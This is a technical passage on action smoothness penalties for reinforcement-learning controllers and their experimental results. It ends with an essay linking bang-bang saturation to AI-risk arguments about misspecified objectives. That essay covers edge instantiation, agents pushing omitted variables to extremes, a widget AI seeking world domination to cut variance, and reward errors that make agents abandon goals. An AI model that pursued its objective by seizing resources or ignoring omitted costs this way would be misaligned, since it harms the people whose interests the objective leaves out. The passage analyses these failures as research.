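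A policy's action can change little from one time step to the next but much more in response to a small sensor error. Suppose a controller brings the cart to rest with a = −x − 2v, and the cart is at x = −0.1 with v = 0.05. The action is zero, so over the next hundredth of a second only the position changes, by half a millimetre, and the action changes by 0.0005. If the velocity sensor is off by 0.01 metres per second, the action changes by 0.02, 40 times as much.

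Spatial smoothness also gives temporal smoothness, since a policy that changes little in every direction changes little along the path the system takes. But it can rule out good policies, such as the cart's fastest one, which switches abruptly between +1 and −1 everywhere along the switching curve. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is its largest slope anywhere, and a policy with Lipschitz constant K can change from +1 to −1 only over an input distance of at least 2/K. A temporal penalty applies only when the cart crosses the curve, which happens once per trip.

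### CAPS and the quadrotor

Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which Mysore and colleagues introduced in 2020, penalizes both kinds of sensitivity. Its two terms are

L_T = ‖μ(sₜ) − μ(sₜ₊₁)‖ and L_S = ‖μ(sₜ) − μ(s̃)‖,

where s̃ is a random state drawn from a Gaussian around sₜ. The temporal term constrains only the direction from each state to the next. The spatial term constrains every direction, over a distance that the designer matches to the expected sensor noise.

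CAPS turned TD3's almost two-valued policy into one close to the ideal straight line in the noiseless task where the best action equals the distance to the goal. Mysore and colleagues also tested CAPS with four algorithms on four standard benchmarks, and the mean smoothness score improved in all 16 combinations. On the pendulum, three of the four algorithms earned less return because the agents took longer to reach the goal.

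They then returned to the drone that Neuroflight had flown with almost three times the current of a PID controller. They reduced Neuroflight's engineered reward to the tracking error plus a term for minimum thrust, and trained ten agents with each version of the penalty. These are the averages from real flights:

| Training method | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
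|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.0011 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.0004 |
| Both terms (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.0002 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, and less than the PID controller, but its tracking error was 79% higher than Neuroflight's. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents could fly, unlike most of Neuroflight's, and training took about a tenth as much data.

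Neuroflight used a different reward, so the improvement can't all be attributed to smoothing. Before the flights, Mysore and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between PPO agents that were all rewarded on tracking error alone. The agents trained with CAPS tracked about as well as the others, with peak motor usage below 20%. But the simulator didn't fully reproduce the drone's dynamics, and real flight needed a baseline thrust of about 30%.

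As the bound predicts, agents trained with only the temporal term were noisier in flight than those trained with a spatial term. But spatial smoothing alone didn't close the gap between simulation and reality. From simulation to flight, the smoothness score rose about 20-fold with only the temporal term, 18-fold with only the spatial term, and 8-fold with both.

### L2C2 and its revision

Kobayashi (2022) argued in *L2C2* that CAPS smooths too much because its spatial term treats near and distant states alike. On a simulated four-legged robot, his CAPS agents barely changed their actions and had a return of 911, compared with 2,724 for agents without smoothing. But he used the settings from the public CAPS code without tuning them for his tasks, so this mainly shows that CAPS needs tuning.

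His alternative, the locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2), sets the size of the neighbourhood from the system's own motion. If the state moves from s to s′ in one step, L2C2 compares the policy at s with the policy at

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ + zᵢ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ),

where i runs over the state variables and each zᵢ is a random number between −1 and 1. The possible values of s̃ fill a box centred on s, with s′ at one corner. The penalty therefore covers many directions, but hardly constrains the policy's response to a variable that has just stayed still. It also gives more weight to points close to s. The four-legged robot kept its return, at 2,763, while the average change in its action fell by 16%.

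*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, a revision of the method by Kobayashi and Naoto Yamanaka, identifies three reasons why the smoothing was so weak. The most relevant one to bang-bang control is the way L2C2 compares two action distributions. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, which for two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart is

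1 − exp(−D²/(8σ²)).

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.12 for D = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 for D = 2. The curve is almost flat near 1, so the original L2C2 discouraged small wobbles but provided almost no gradient for reducing a full reversal from one limit to the other.

The revision instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is D²/(2σ²) for the same two Gaussians and has a gradient that grows with D. It also prioritizes the pairs of states with the largest differences, whereas the original averaged over all pairs. The third change corrects the weights, which in the original depend on the largest |zᵢ|. With many state variables, at least one |zᵢ| is nearly always close to 1, so almost every comparison gets the minimum weight.

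The revised penalty smoothed the actions more in every combination of three tasks and two algorithms, and usually raised the return, over 20 training runs per combination. On Ant, another simulated four-legged robot, stronger smoothing reduced speed somewhat. Kobayashi and Yamanaka also tested the penalty on a Unitree Go2, a real four-legged robot. In ten trials, the robot walked with lower joint torques and used less energy than with the unsmoothed policy, with a similar tracking error. It also stayed upright through sudden sideways commands that made it fall with the unsmoothed policy.

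### Did smoothing the value function do the work?

The original L2C2 also penalized rapid changes in the value function. Because its policy penalty had so little effect in the new tests, *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* suggests that the good results in earlier studies came indirectly, from smoothing the value function. This is plausible because, by the formula of Lee, Kwak and colleagues in the previous section, the best action jumps less when the slope of Q changes less between neighbouring states.

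But the 2026 revision offers the idea in a single sentence and doesn't test it, and an experiment in the original study counts against it. Kobayashi trained a version without the value penalty and measured the average change in action per step:

| Task | No smoothing | L2C2 | L2C2 without the value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swingup | 0.084 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Reacher | 0.132 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
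| Hopper | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.141 |
| Ant | 0.635 | 0.531 | 0.521 |

Removing the value penalty didn't make the actions less smooth and hardly changed the returns. Kobayashi's critic was already unusually stable because he averaged five value estimates and updated their targets slowly. When he updated the targets faster, the value penalty seemed to improve the score on Swingup. The penalty's indirect effect may therefore matter with a less stable critic, but it doesn't explain the smoothness in his 2022 experiments. The suggestion also covers a 2024 benchmark by Christmann and colleagues, and this ablation can't show whether it is right there.

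### Zigzags and predicted actions

CAPS penalizes a steady turn of the steering wheel as much as a zigzag with steps of the same size. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to penalize only the zigzag. Their method, Grad-CAPS, compares each change in action with the next one. With Δaₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁, its penalty for a single action component is

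|Δaₜ₊₁ − Δaₜ| × tanh(1/|aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁|),

with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. The second factor raises the penalty when the action ends up close to where it started. Like the CAPS temporal term, this constrains the policy only along the paths the system takes, but over three consecutive states instead of two.

This shape suits bang-bang control better. The penalty is zero for a steady ramp, about 1.85 in total for a single switch from +1 to −1, and 4 at every step for alternating between the limits. Under the CAPS temporal term, the penalty is 2 for a single switch and 2 at every step for alternating.

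In tests with SAC on HalfCheetah, CAPS reduced the average change in action by 39% but cut the return by 22%. Grad-CAPS kept the return but reduced the change in action by only 10%, so part of its advantage over CAPS there came from smoothing less. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the change in action by 34% and had a slightly higher return than plain SAC.

Kwak and Hwang use a variant of this temporal term in their own method, Action Smoothing by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States (ASAP). Their spatial term avoids made-up states like those in CAPS and L2C2. It treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. A second output of the actor network, π_P, learns to predict the next action from the previous state, and the penalty is

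‖μ(sₜ) − π_P(sₜ₋₁)‖².

ASAP holds the predicted action fixed during this update, so it constrains the policy along the directions in which chance can move the next state. If the previous state determined the next one, a perfect predictor would match any policy, and the penalty would be zero however jumpy the policy was. In a deterministic simulator, the only randomness comes from the agent's exploration.

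Most of ASAP's smoothing in PPO seems to come from its temporal term, Grad-CAPS. In Kwak and Hwang's ablation on Hopper, Grad-CAPS alone lowered the smoothness score from 1.709 to 0.241, and adding the spatial term lowered it to 0.179. On Walker, the score fell from 1.764 to 0.541 and then to 0.345. In a simulated reaching task with a Franka robot arm, the full method made the actions 31% smoother and reduced the average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres.

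### Limiting the slope in every direction

Other methods limit the slope matrix J itself. LipsNet (2023) computes J every time the policy acts and rescales the output to limit the slope, which slows down the controller. LipsNet++ (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalizes ‖J‖ during training, so the controller doesn't have to compute J while running. It also adds a filter that works on the frequencies in the input.

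Lipschitz-constrained policies (LCP), also published in 2025 and designed for walking humanoids, add the squared gradient of the policy's log-probability to the actor's loss:

E‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖².

For a Gaussian policy with one action and a constant standard deviation σ, the gradient is (a − μ)/σ² times the slope of μ. The average of (a − μ)² is σ², so the penalty comes to

‖∇ₛμ‖²/σ².

LCP thus penalizes the slope in every direction, but penalizes it less when the policy is noisier. If the agent also learns σ, it can lower this penalty by adding noise instead of making its mean action smoother.

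A designer can also build a guaranteed maximum slope into the policy network. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) tested this on a pendulum swing-up task. The unconstrained policy had sharp boundaries where the torque flipped from one limit to the other. Capping the Lipschitz constant at 4 made those boundaries gradual and hardly changed the reward, which was −157 with the cap and −153 without it. The smoother policy also held the pendulum upright when its observations arrived a tenth of a second late, while the unconstrained policy failed.

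Capping the policy's slope at 3 harmed performance, probably because no good policy for this task is that smooth. The type of network also matters. The simplest approach limits each layer separately, which can make the whole network much flatter than the cap requires. In Pong, two networks of this kind never learned to win with a cap of 20 or less, but a design with a tighter estimate of the overall slope learned to win with a cap of 10.

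### How a temporal penalty can smooth in space

Ahn and colleagues question whether a spatial penalty is needed at all. Their method, released in October 2026, is Conditioning for Action using only Temporal Smoothness (CATS). It squares the CAPS temporal term:

L_T = E‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the state that follows s. They prove that reducing this term also limits how much the actions can differ between states that lead to the same successor.

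To see why, fix a successor s′, and let s₁ and s₂ be two states drawn independently from those that lead to it. Let m be the average action over all such states. The average squared difference between the actions at s₁ and s₂ is twice the variance of the action:

E‖μ(s₁) − μ(s₂)‖² = 2E‖μ(s₁) − m‖².

The temporal penalty at this successor is the same variance plus the squared distance between m and the action at s′:

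E‖μ(s₁) − μ(s′)‖² = E‖μ(s₁) − m‖² + ‖m − μ(s′)‖².

The last term can't be negative. Averaging over all successors therefore gives

L_S ≤ 2L_T,

where L_S is the average squared difference between the actions of states that share a successor. For example, if two equally likely states have actions 0.4 and 0.6 and the successor has action 0.5, L_T is 0.01 and L_S is 0.02, so the two sides are equal. Both states pull towards the same successor's action and so end up close to each other.

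Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove spatial smoothness, and they add the hypothesis that nearby states often have overlapping sets of possible successors. For the cart, that overlap is small. If exploration noise changes the push by 0.6, the velocity after a hundredth of a second changes by only 0.006 metres per second. The states that lead to the same successor lie on a short line, almost entirely in the velocity direction, so the proof barely applies to errors in the position sensor. The penalty may still help with those errors, because a network that is smooth along many paths may also be smooth between them, but this would need to be tested in experiments.

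CATS also increases the penalty's weight linearly from zero to λ during training, so after k of K training steps the weight is (k/K)λ. The agent can first learn to do the task with abrupt actions and then learn to smooth them out.

### CATS in simulation

Ahn and colleagues tested CATS with PPO and SAC on five tasks. They trained ten agents for each combination and evaluated each agent on ten new random seeds:

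| Task and algorithm | Return without smoothing | Return with CATS | Smoothness score without smoothing | Smoothness score with CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 1,411 | 2,973 | 1.464 | 0.127 |
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 | 3,002 | 1.162 | 0.222 |
| Walker, PPO | 3,510 | 4,071 | 1.682 | 0.407 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 221 | 227 | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| Pendulum, PPO | −218 | −184 | 0.469 | 0.343 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,656 | 4,251 | 2.286 | 0.557 |
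| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 | 3,046 | 1.507 | 0.259 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 | 4,714 | 1.268 | 0.419 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 276 | 278 | 0.424 | 0.196 |
| Pendulum, SAC | −149 | −149 | 0.984 | 0.291 |

The smoothness score fell by 63.2% on average, with reductions ranging from 7% to 91%. The mean return never fell. Many of the gains in return are small compared with the variation between training runs, but PPO's gain on Ant is not.

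The comparison with other methods is less even. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ with the same budget, choosing the smoothest setting that kept the return close to the plain agent's. For CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP, they reused the settings collected for the ASAP paper. Some of those methods might have produced smoother actions with larger weights. On PPO Hopper, for instance, CAPS scored 0.471 and CATS scored 0.222, but a separate experiment using only CAPS's temporal term reached scores around 0.2 once its weight was high enough.

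That experiment is a better test of the main idea because it compares methods at equal smoothness. On Hopper and Walker, the temporal term of CAPS, its spatial term and LipsNet++ gave similar returns under moderate smoothing. Under strong smoothing, the temporal term preserved much more of the return than the other two. This fits the argument that a penalty in every direction rules out useful changes in action.

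The ablation compared CATS with a constant weight, set either to λ/2, the average weight in CATS, or to λ, its final weight:

| Training method | Ant, PPO: return | Ant, PPO: score | Walker, PPO: return | Walker, PPO: score | Ant, SAC: return | Ant, SAC: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ/2 | 3,024 | 0.163 | 3,777 | 0.459 | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Constant λ | 2,973 | 0.124 | 3,188 | 0.342 | 2,572 | 0.290 |
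| Increasing weight (CATS) | 2,973 | 0.127 | 4,071 | 0.407 | 4,251 | 0.557 |

CATS had a higher return than both constant weights in five of six combinations of task and algorithm, with the largest difference for SAC on Ant. The exception was PPO on Ant, which was also the most striking result. The increasing weight does not explain that result, because a constant temporal penalty, essentially half of CAPS with a larger weight, achieved the same.

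CATS also added less training time than the other methods (19.8%, compared with 28.6% to 83.5%), and it has only one setting to tune.

### Noisy sensors and a real robot arm

To test spatial smoothness, Ahn and colleagues added random errors to the observations of the trained Hopper and Walker agents. At the highest noise level, the errors were up to half of each observation's normal standard deviation. At every noise level, the CATS agents had higher returns and smoother actions than the agents without smoothing. For example, at the highest level, SAC's return on Hopper was 1,846 with CATS and 1,114 without it.

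But the advantage in smoothness shrank as noise increased. In that same combination, the CATS agents' score was 83% lower than the plain agents' without noise, but only 43% lower with the most noise. On PPO Walker, CAPS gave smoother actions than CATS at the three highest noise levels, although CATS was smoother without noise. An explicit spatial penalty like the one in CAPS can therefore still help when sensors are noisy.

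Ahn and colleagues also measured how much the actions differed between states with almost the same successor. With PPO on Hopper, the average squared difference fell from 0.384 to 0.006. This agrees with their proof, but the number would also fall if the policy varied less everywhere. In direct tests of the response to noise, which are more informative, CATS was about as insensitive as several methods with spatial penalties, except with SAC on LunarLander. Adding noise to the successor states in the penalty reduced the sensitivity further but also lowered the return somewhat.

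Finally, they trained agents in simulation to control a Franka arm and ran the best simulated policy from each method on the real arm. In the first task, the arm had to hold its tip near a target for one second, and in the second it had to place a cube near a target:

| Method | Held within 10 cm | Held within 5 cm | Cube placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 18 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
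| CATS | 26 of 36 | 6 of 36 | 5 of 10 |

Without smoothing, the real arm oscillated too much to stay near the target, so smoothing clearly helped with the first task. Ten attempts are too few to rank the methods on the second task. Only one trained policy represents each method, so the difference between CATS and CAPS could come from the particular training run. Smooth actions didn't make the arm precise. The CATS agents had held the tip within 5 centimetres every time in simulation, but the real arm did so in only a sixth of its attempts.

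### What these penalties do to saturation

These penalties do not directly address saturation. A policy that always outputs +1 incurs zero penalty under all of them, because its action is the same in the next state, in a nearby state and in a randomly perturbed one, and its slope is zero everywhere.

A smoothness penalty can favour saturation if it applies to actions after tanh. The actor can make its actions less sensitive to the state by making u, its output before tanh, change more slowly, but also by moving u further into the flat part of tanh.

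When the task requires the action to change direction, the penalties discourage saturation. Replacing a switch between +1 and −1 with one between +0.5 and −0.5 halves the CAPS temporal term and quarters the squared version in CATS. We should therefore expect smoothing to reduce rapid switching between the limits, by making the switches rarer or smaller, but not to affect long, steady pushes at the limit.

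The few available observations are mixed. CAPS made TD3's almost two-valued policy nearly linear in the tracking task and reduced the simulated drone's peak motor usage. In several of the tests in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, however, the average squared size of the actions rose as they became smoother. Neither peak motor usage nor average squared size measures how often actions are near their limits, but these results show that reducing jitter doesn't always make actions smaller.

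Most of the other comparisons report only return and smoothness, so even the large improvement for PPO on Ant is hard to interpret. The standard Ant reward subtracts half the sum of the squared actions at every step. With eight motors at full force, that is 4 points per step, or 4,000 over a full 1,000-step episode. CATS could therefore have raised the return just by making the actions smaller, which would also lower the smoothness score because that score is proportional to the size of the action. Or it could have made the robot walk better with equally large actions. Measuring near-boundary occupancy and the number of jumps between limits on the same trained agents would distinguish the two explanations.

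These measurements should cover both the actions sampled in training and the mean actions. CAPS and CATS smooth only the mean, so they don't directly reduce saturation that comes from a large σ, one of the two causes in He and colleagues' muscle agent. LCP could make this kind of saturation worse, because a larger σ lowers its penalty.

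## What bang-bang control shows about optimizers and extreme solutions

The noise loophole in LCP is a small gap between what an objective rewards and what its designer wants. People who worry about advanced AI expect similar gaps in systems that can do far more damage than a walking robot. One version of their argument closely resembles the sign rule.

### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described the problem in *edge instantiation*, an article for the website Arbital. His first example is an AI that learns from pictures to recognize smiling people and is given the goal of producing as many smiles as possible, with the intention of making people happy. The objective doesn't depend on the size of a smile, and more smiles fit if each one is smaller, so maximizing the number pushes the size to its minimum. The highest-scoring outcome is a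 universe full of microscopic smiling faces.

The article credits the general observation to Russell, who wrote in 2014 that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Neither of them mentions optimal control. Russell offers no proof, and his "often" leaves open when the claim holds. For the cart, one can work this out. The argument that its motor will run at full force has four premises:

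- The objective omits some cost of the action, such as heat in the motor.
- A little more of the action still improves the objective.
- Only a hard limit stops the action from growing further.
- The optimizer is strong enough to find and take small improvements.

If all four conditions hold, the action goes to its limit. Three of them explain why this happens, and the fourth, the omitted cost, is why it might be bad.

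### A lamp on the cart

Suppose the cart has a warning lamp whose brightness b can be anything from 0 to 1, and the objective is still to arrive as soon as possible. If the lamp has its own battery, its brightness doesn't affect the arrival time. Its switching function is therefore zero throughout, and the maximum principle allows any brightness at any moment. Leaving the lamp out of the objective doesn't push its brightness to an extreme.

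Now suppose the lamp and the motor share a battery, and at full brightness the lamp reduces the motor's maximum force by one part in a million. The fastest one-metre trip then takes

T = 2/√(1 − 10⁻⁶b) ≈ 2 + 10⁻⁶b seconds.

The optimal controller keeps the lamp off because this saves up to a millionth of a second. If the lamp was there to warn pedestrians, they lose all of its benefit for this tiny saving.

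Russell's remark therefore applies to variables that the objective omits but that affect something it includes. A variable with no such effect could end up at any value. This condition may exclude few variables in practice, since most things draw on the same limited space, energy, money or time.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the claim that relies on this competition. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and raising any of them uses up a shared resource. A robot maximizes an objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower an ignored attribute a little and use the freed resource to raise one in its objective.

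The proof requires only that lowering an ignored attribute always frees some of the resource, so nothing has to be linear. Linearity isn't needed for a single action either, because a function that rises across a whole interval is highest at the upper end even if its graph is curved. A linear function rises or falls across the whole interval whenever φ isn't zero, but a nonlinear function can do so too.

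### What curvature can and cannot prevent

A quadratic action cost can keep the best action inside its limits, but diminishing returns alone aren't enough. If an agent maximizes the logarithm of the number of widgets it makes, each extra widget adds less than the one before but still adds something. The agent should keep making widgets until it runs out of resources, unless the objective also includes a cost that eventually outweighs the gain.

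Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the optimum sets those two to about 7.07 each and the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

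Curvature gives the two included attributes a moderate balance, because each further increase in either one uses more resources than the last. It has no such effect on diversity and well-being. If these two could fall below zero, though, lowering them past zero would increase their squares and use up resources, so the optimum would leave both at zero, in the middle of their range. This would violate the theorem's requirement that lowering an attribute always frees resources, and its conclusion would fail.

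A target in the middle of a range might also seem to remove the push towards extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises this objection to Russell's remark and then answers it. Suppose a factory AI could make 15 widgets by working efficiently or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. If its target is exactly 15, domination looks pointless. But random events change the number v of widgets, and with a reward of −(v − 15)² the expected reward is

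−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Ordinary work can make the second term zero. Reducing the first term, the variance, further requires removing sources of uncertainty, for instance by building excess capacity or controlling the supply chain. The agent then pushes the variance to an extreme.

Control theory supports part of this. Without disturbances, the point on a line from the singular-arc example goes to zero and stops. With random disturbances it never stays exactly at zero, so the best control moves it back at full speed almost all the time. The target is moderate, but the action is almost always at a limit. If the maximum speed is A, and the disturbances alone would spread the point's position by a standard deviation of σ after one second, the long-run variance is

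σ⁴/(2A²).

With σ = 1 metre, the variance is 0.5 at a maximum speed of one metre per second and 0.125 at two. A faster motor always reduces the variance, so an agent that could upgrade its own motor would have a reason to. But the gain soon becomes tiny. Going from 10 to 20 metres per second reduces the variance by less than 0.004, and even a modest penalty for upgrading would outweigh that. The post's argument about taking over the world applies only to an agent that gives up almost nothing to gain more control.

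### How strong the optimizer has to be

An ideal optimizer switches off the lamp even if doing so saves only a millionth of a second, but a trained critic whose estimates are off by 1% can't detect a difference that small.

Suppose the controller is a soft optimizer, as in SAC, and chooses one brightness for the whole trip with a probability density proportional to exp(−T/α), where α is the temperature. At α = 0.001, the average brightness is 49.99%, almost exactly the 50% it would be if the lamp had its own battery. Bringing the average down to 10% requires a temperature of one ten-millionth. The claim about "any non-zero marginal value" therefore applies only to perfect optimizers. A real optimizer has a limited resolution, and it leaves a variable roughly where it was if the gain from moving it is smaller than that.

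If more capable systems have a finer resolution, they should push more of the omitted variables to their limits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a similar trend from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. Optimizing a measure at first improves the thing it stands for, but the paper argues that misalignment becomes more likely and more severe as capabilities grow. The lamp example fits this trend, because tests on a weak optimizer would find the lamp at a harmless brightness, but a stronger optimizer with the same objective would turn it off.

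A stronger optimizer could also have the opposite effect, because it makes better use of the penalties that the objective includes. For example, it would respond to a small heat penalty that a weaker one couldn't detect. Greater strength makes the outcome follow the objective more closely, which is harmful only to the extent that the objective is wrong.

### Saturation is weak evidence of optimization

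Extreme behavior does not show that an agent is a powerful optimizer. A controller that chooses between +1 and −1 by coin toss is always saturated but optimizes nothing. In Shamass's minimum-time cart experiment, the agent whose extreme behavior would have suggested a powerful optimizer almost never reached the mark. His diagnosis is that getting to a limit is easy, and that the hard part of a bang-bang problem is switching at the right moment.

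Moderate behavior doesn't show that an optimizer is weak, either. With a quadratic cost of ρ = 4, the cart's optimal controller never exceeds half force, however much computing power goes into finding it.

A more informative test is to change which action is valuable and see whether the agent's behavior follows. If the target moves from a metre ahead of the cart to a metre behind it, a controller that minimizes arrival time reverses its first push, while a network whose output is stuck in the flat part of tanh keeps pushing the same way. Similarly, an agent that spends its entire budget on every task may have learned that each extra dollar helps, or it may have learned to spend everything whether or not it helps.

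### Whether the extreme is the harm

Using full force is the fastest way to cover a metre, and nothing is wrong with that if heat, wear and electricity really don't matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede the same about their first theorem, writing that driving the ignored attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". They need further conditions to guarantee harm. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough to cancel the gains from the others.

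For the cart, one can calculate how much harm the omission does. Suppose the true cost of a trip is its duration plus ρ times the heat, ∫a²dt, but the controller minimizes only the duration. It makes the same two-second trip whatever ρ is:

| True weight of heat, ρ | Cost of the fastest trip | Lowest possible cost | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.27 | 22% |
| 10 | 22 | 5.81 | 279% |

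The actions are identical in all three rows, so a recording of them wouldn't show whether the omission was trivial or disastrous. The harm depends on the omitted cost, which an observer has to identify separately.

This is also a problem for benchmarks. Most of Seyde and colleagues' tasks had no action penalty, so an agent that saturates its actions may be doing what the benchmark rewards. The builder of a real robot, however, has to pay for energy and maintenance. Seyde and colleagues warn that an agent can raise its return by exploiting peculiarities of the task and the simulator, and conclude that return alone isn't enough to compare algorithms.

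The actuator's limits also determine how dangerous the extreme actions can be. An engineer who chooses a one-newton motor, for example, decides in advance that the controller can never push with more than one newton of force.

### Penalties as patches

According to *edge instantiation*, blocking one extreme solution usually leads to another. In its example, an AI that has to fill a cauldron with water floods the workplace. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so the AI uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines that flood the workplace instead.

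Some remedies for bang-bang control fail in a similar but milder way. A rate penalty still permits constant full force, and a hard limit on the rate of change leads to actions that change at the maximum allowed rate, as in the learning method of Kim and colleagues. A ban on saturated actions works little better. If the cart may not use |a| ≥ 0.9, the best control pushes at just under 0.9 in each direction. Near-boundary occupancy falls from 100% to zero, but the trip takes only 5% longer and the motor still produces 85% as much heat as before.

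The rate penalty targets changes in the action, and the ban targets the researchers' own measure of saturation, so neither targets the omitted cost. An engineer who cares about heat can add it to the objective. Heat in an electric motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the force, so the right term is ρa², and the engineer can estimate ρ using a thermometer and an electricity bill. The resulting control uses moderate force when the reduction in heat is worth the extra time. If heat was the only missing cost, no new extreme appears elsewhere.

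In this example, a rough estimate of ρ is enough to avoid most of the harm from ignoring heat. If the true value is 1, a controller that ignores heat has a cost 22% above the minimum, while one that uses half the true value is 3% above it and one that uses double is 4% above it.

This is a strong reply to the claim that patches always fail, and ordinary engineering depends on patching. But patching works here because the cart has one motor and a short list of costs, so the engineer knows every action the controller can take and can calculate the new optimum after each change to the objective. The cauldron AI can build machines that its designer never thought of, so the designer can't check in advance that the optimum left after a patch is safe. A heat penalty also wouldn't help the lamp, which needs its own term in the objective.

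*Edge instantiation* considers three broad remedies for an agent with many more options: an objective that covers everything people care about, an optimizer that optimizes less hard, and an agent that avoids large effects on the world. The heat penalty is an example of the first, and SAC's entropy bonus is an example of the second.

Yudkowsky is sceptical of agents that aim only for "good enough", because an extreme solution can be good enough too. For example, the near cart from the section on Pontryagin's principle could meet a two-second deadline with either gentle or full pushes, so some other part of the system determines which it uses. If that part selects, say, the controls that take the least memory to store, it may well select full pushes.

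Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse the third remedy in their model. If the robot can keep the ignored attributes unchanged, any gain in its objective is also a real gain for people. They acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of ignored attributes is long and unknown. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees steady improvement up to a point, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the robot may waste resources, the best result people can guarantee is zero gain, by switching it off immediately.

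### From motors to general agents

An AI agent that writes software or runs a business doesn't control torque, so for the argument to carry over, it has to control some other quantity that has a range, such as money spent, computing time used or number of people contacted. Using more of it has to keep improving the agent's objective across the whole range, after counting every cost the objective includes. The objective also has to omit a cost that becomes serious near the limit, and the agent has to optimize precisely enough to act on the improvement.

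If these conditions hold, the conclusion follows for the same reason as it does for the cart, so the cart is more than an analogy. The conditions don't require motors, differential equations or short time steps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows that a shared resource is enough to connect the omitted variables to the objective, and most agents that act in the world will share resources with people.

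Extreme solutions can also be optimal without control-affine dynamics. In a problem with a finite number of states and actions, the long-run average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state-action pair, where each weight is the share of time the agent spends on that pair. This sum is linear in the shares, however complicated the environment is. The possible shares form a set with flat sides, and a linear function on such a set reaches its maximum at a corner. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses this geometry to study agents whose reward slightly overvalues an intermediate step.

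In its main example, reaching the final goal brings a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The mistaken reward lets an agent collect an average of M/20 per step by staying at the intermediate step. If a full cycle through the final goal takes more than 20 steps, staying earns more, so the best policy never tries for the goal again. As with the sign rule, a small error in the objective produces a complete change in behavior, but only if the error is large enough to make staying more rewarding than completing the cycle. If a cycle took only ten steps, a mistaken average of M/20 would change nothing.

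The corners in this picture also aren't extreme in the sense that matters for safety. A corner usually corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, so always pushing at half force is as much a corner as always pushing at full force. This form of linearity explains why optimal policies needn't be random, but it doesn't explain why they would be dangerous or strange.

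There are good reasons to doubt that general agents meet the conditions. Many of their choices have no natural order from less to more, such as which of two designs to build. A business that keeps sending advertisements eventually annoys its customers, so if its objective includes next year's sales, the best number to send is well below the maximum. An agent that doesn't fully understand its environment also has a reason to avoid steps it can't undo, since they might rule out better options later. But this caution serves the agent's own objective, and it wouldn't protect the lamp, because the agent can switch it back on at any time.

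The greatest uncertainty is about the optimizer. The sign rule describes an optimal controller, but a general agent is a trained network that may only roughly pursue the objective its designers wrote down. Even in simulated robots, where the reward is explicit and the action limits are known, the amount of saturation changed greatly with the entropy bonus or the learning algorithm. The objective alone is therefore unlikely to be enough to predict the behavior of a much more complicated agent.

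One can test this for a particular agent and resource by raising the cap on that resource. Suppose an agent uses all ten of the web searches it is allowed per task, and nothing in its objective penalizes a search. If the cap is raised to a hundred, the agent should use about a hundred, provided that every extra search is worth something to it and it optimizes well enough to take advantage of that. If it stops at twelve, further searches no longer seem worthwhile to it, and the original cap was only slightly below that point. If it uses a hundred, one would still need to check whether the extra searches improve its results, since an agent that has merely learned to continue until something stops it would do the same.
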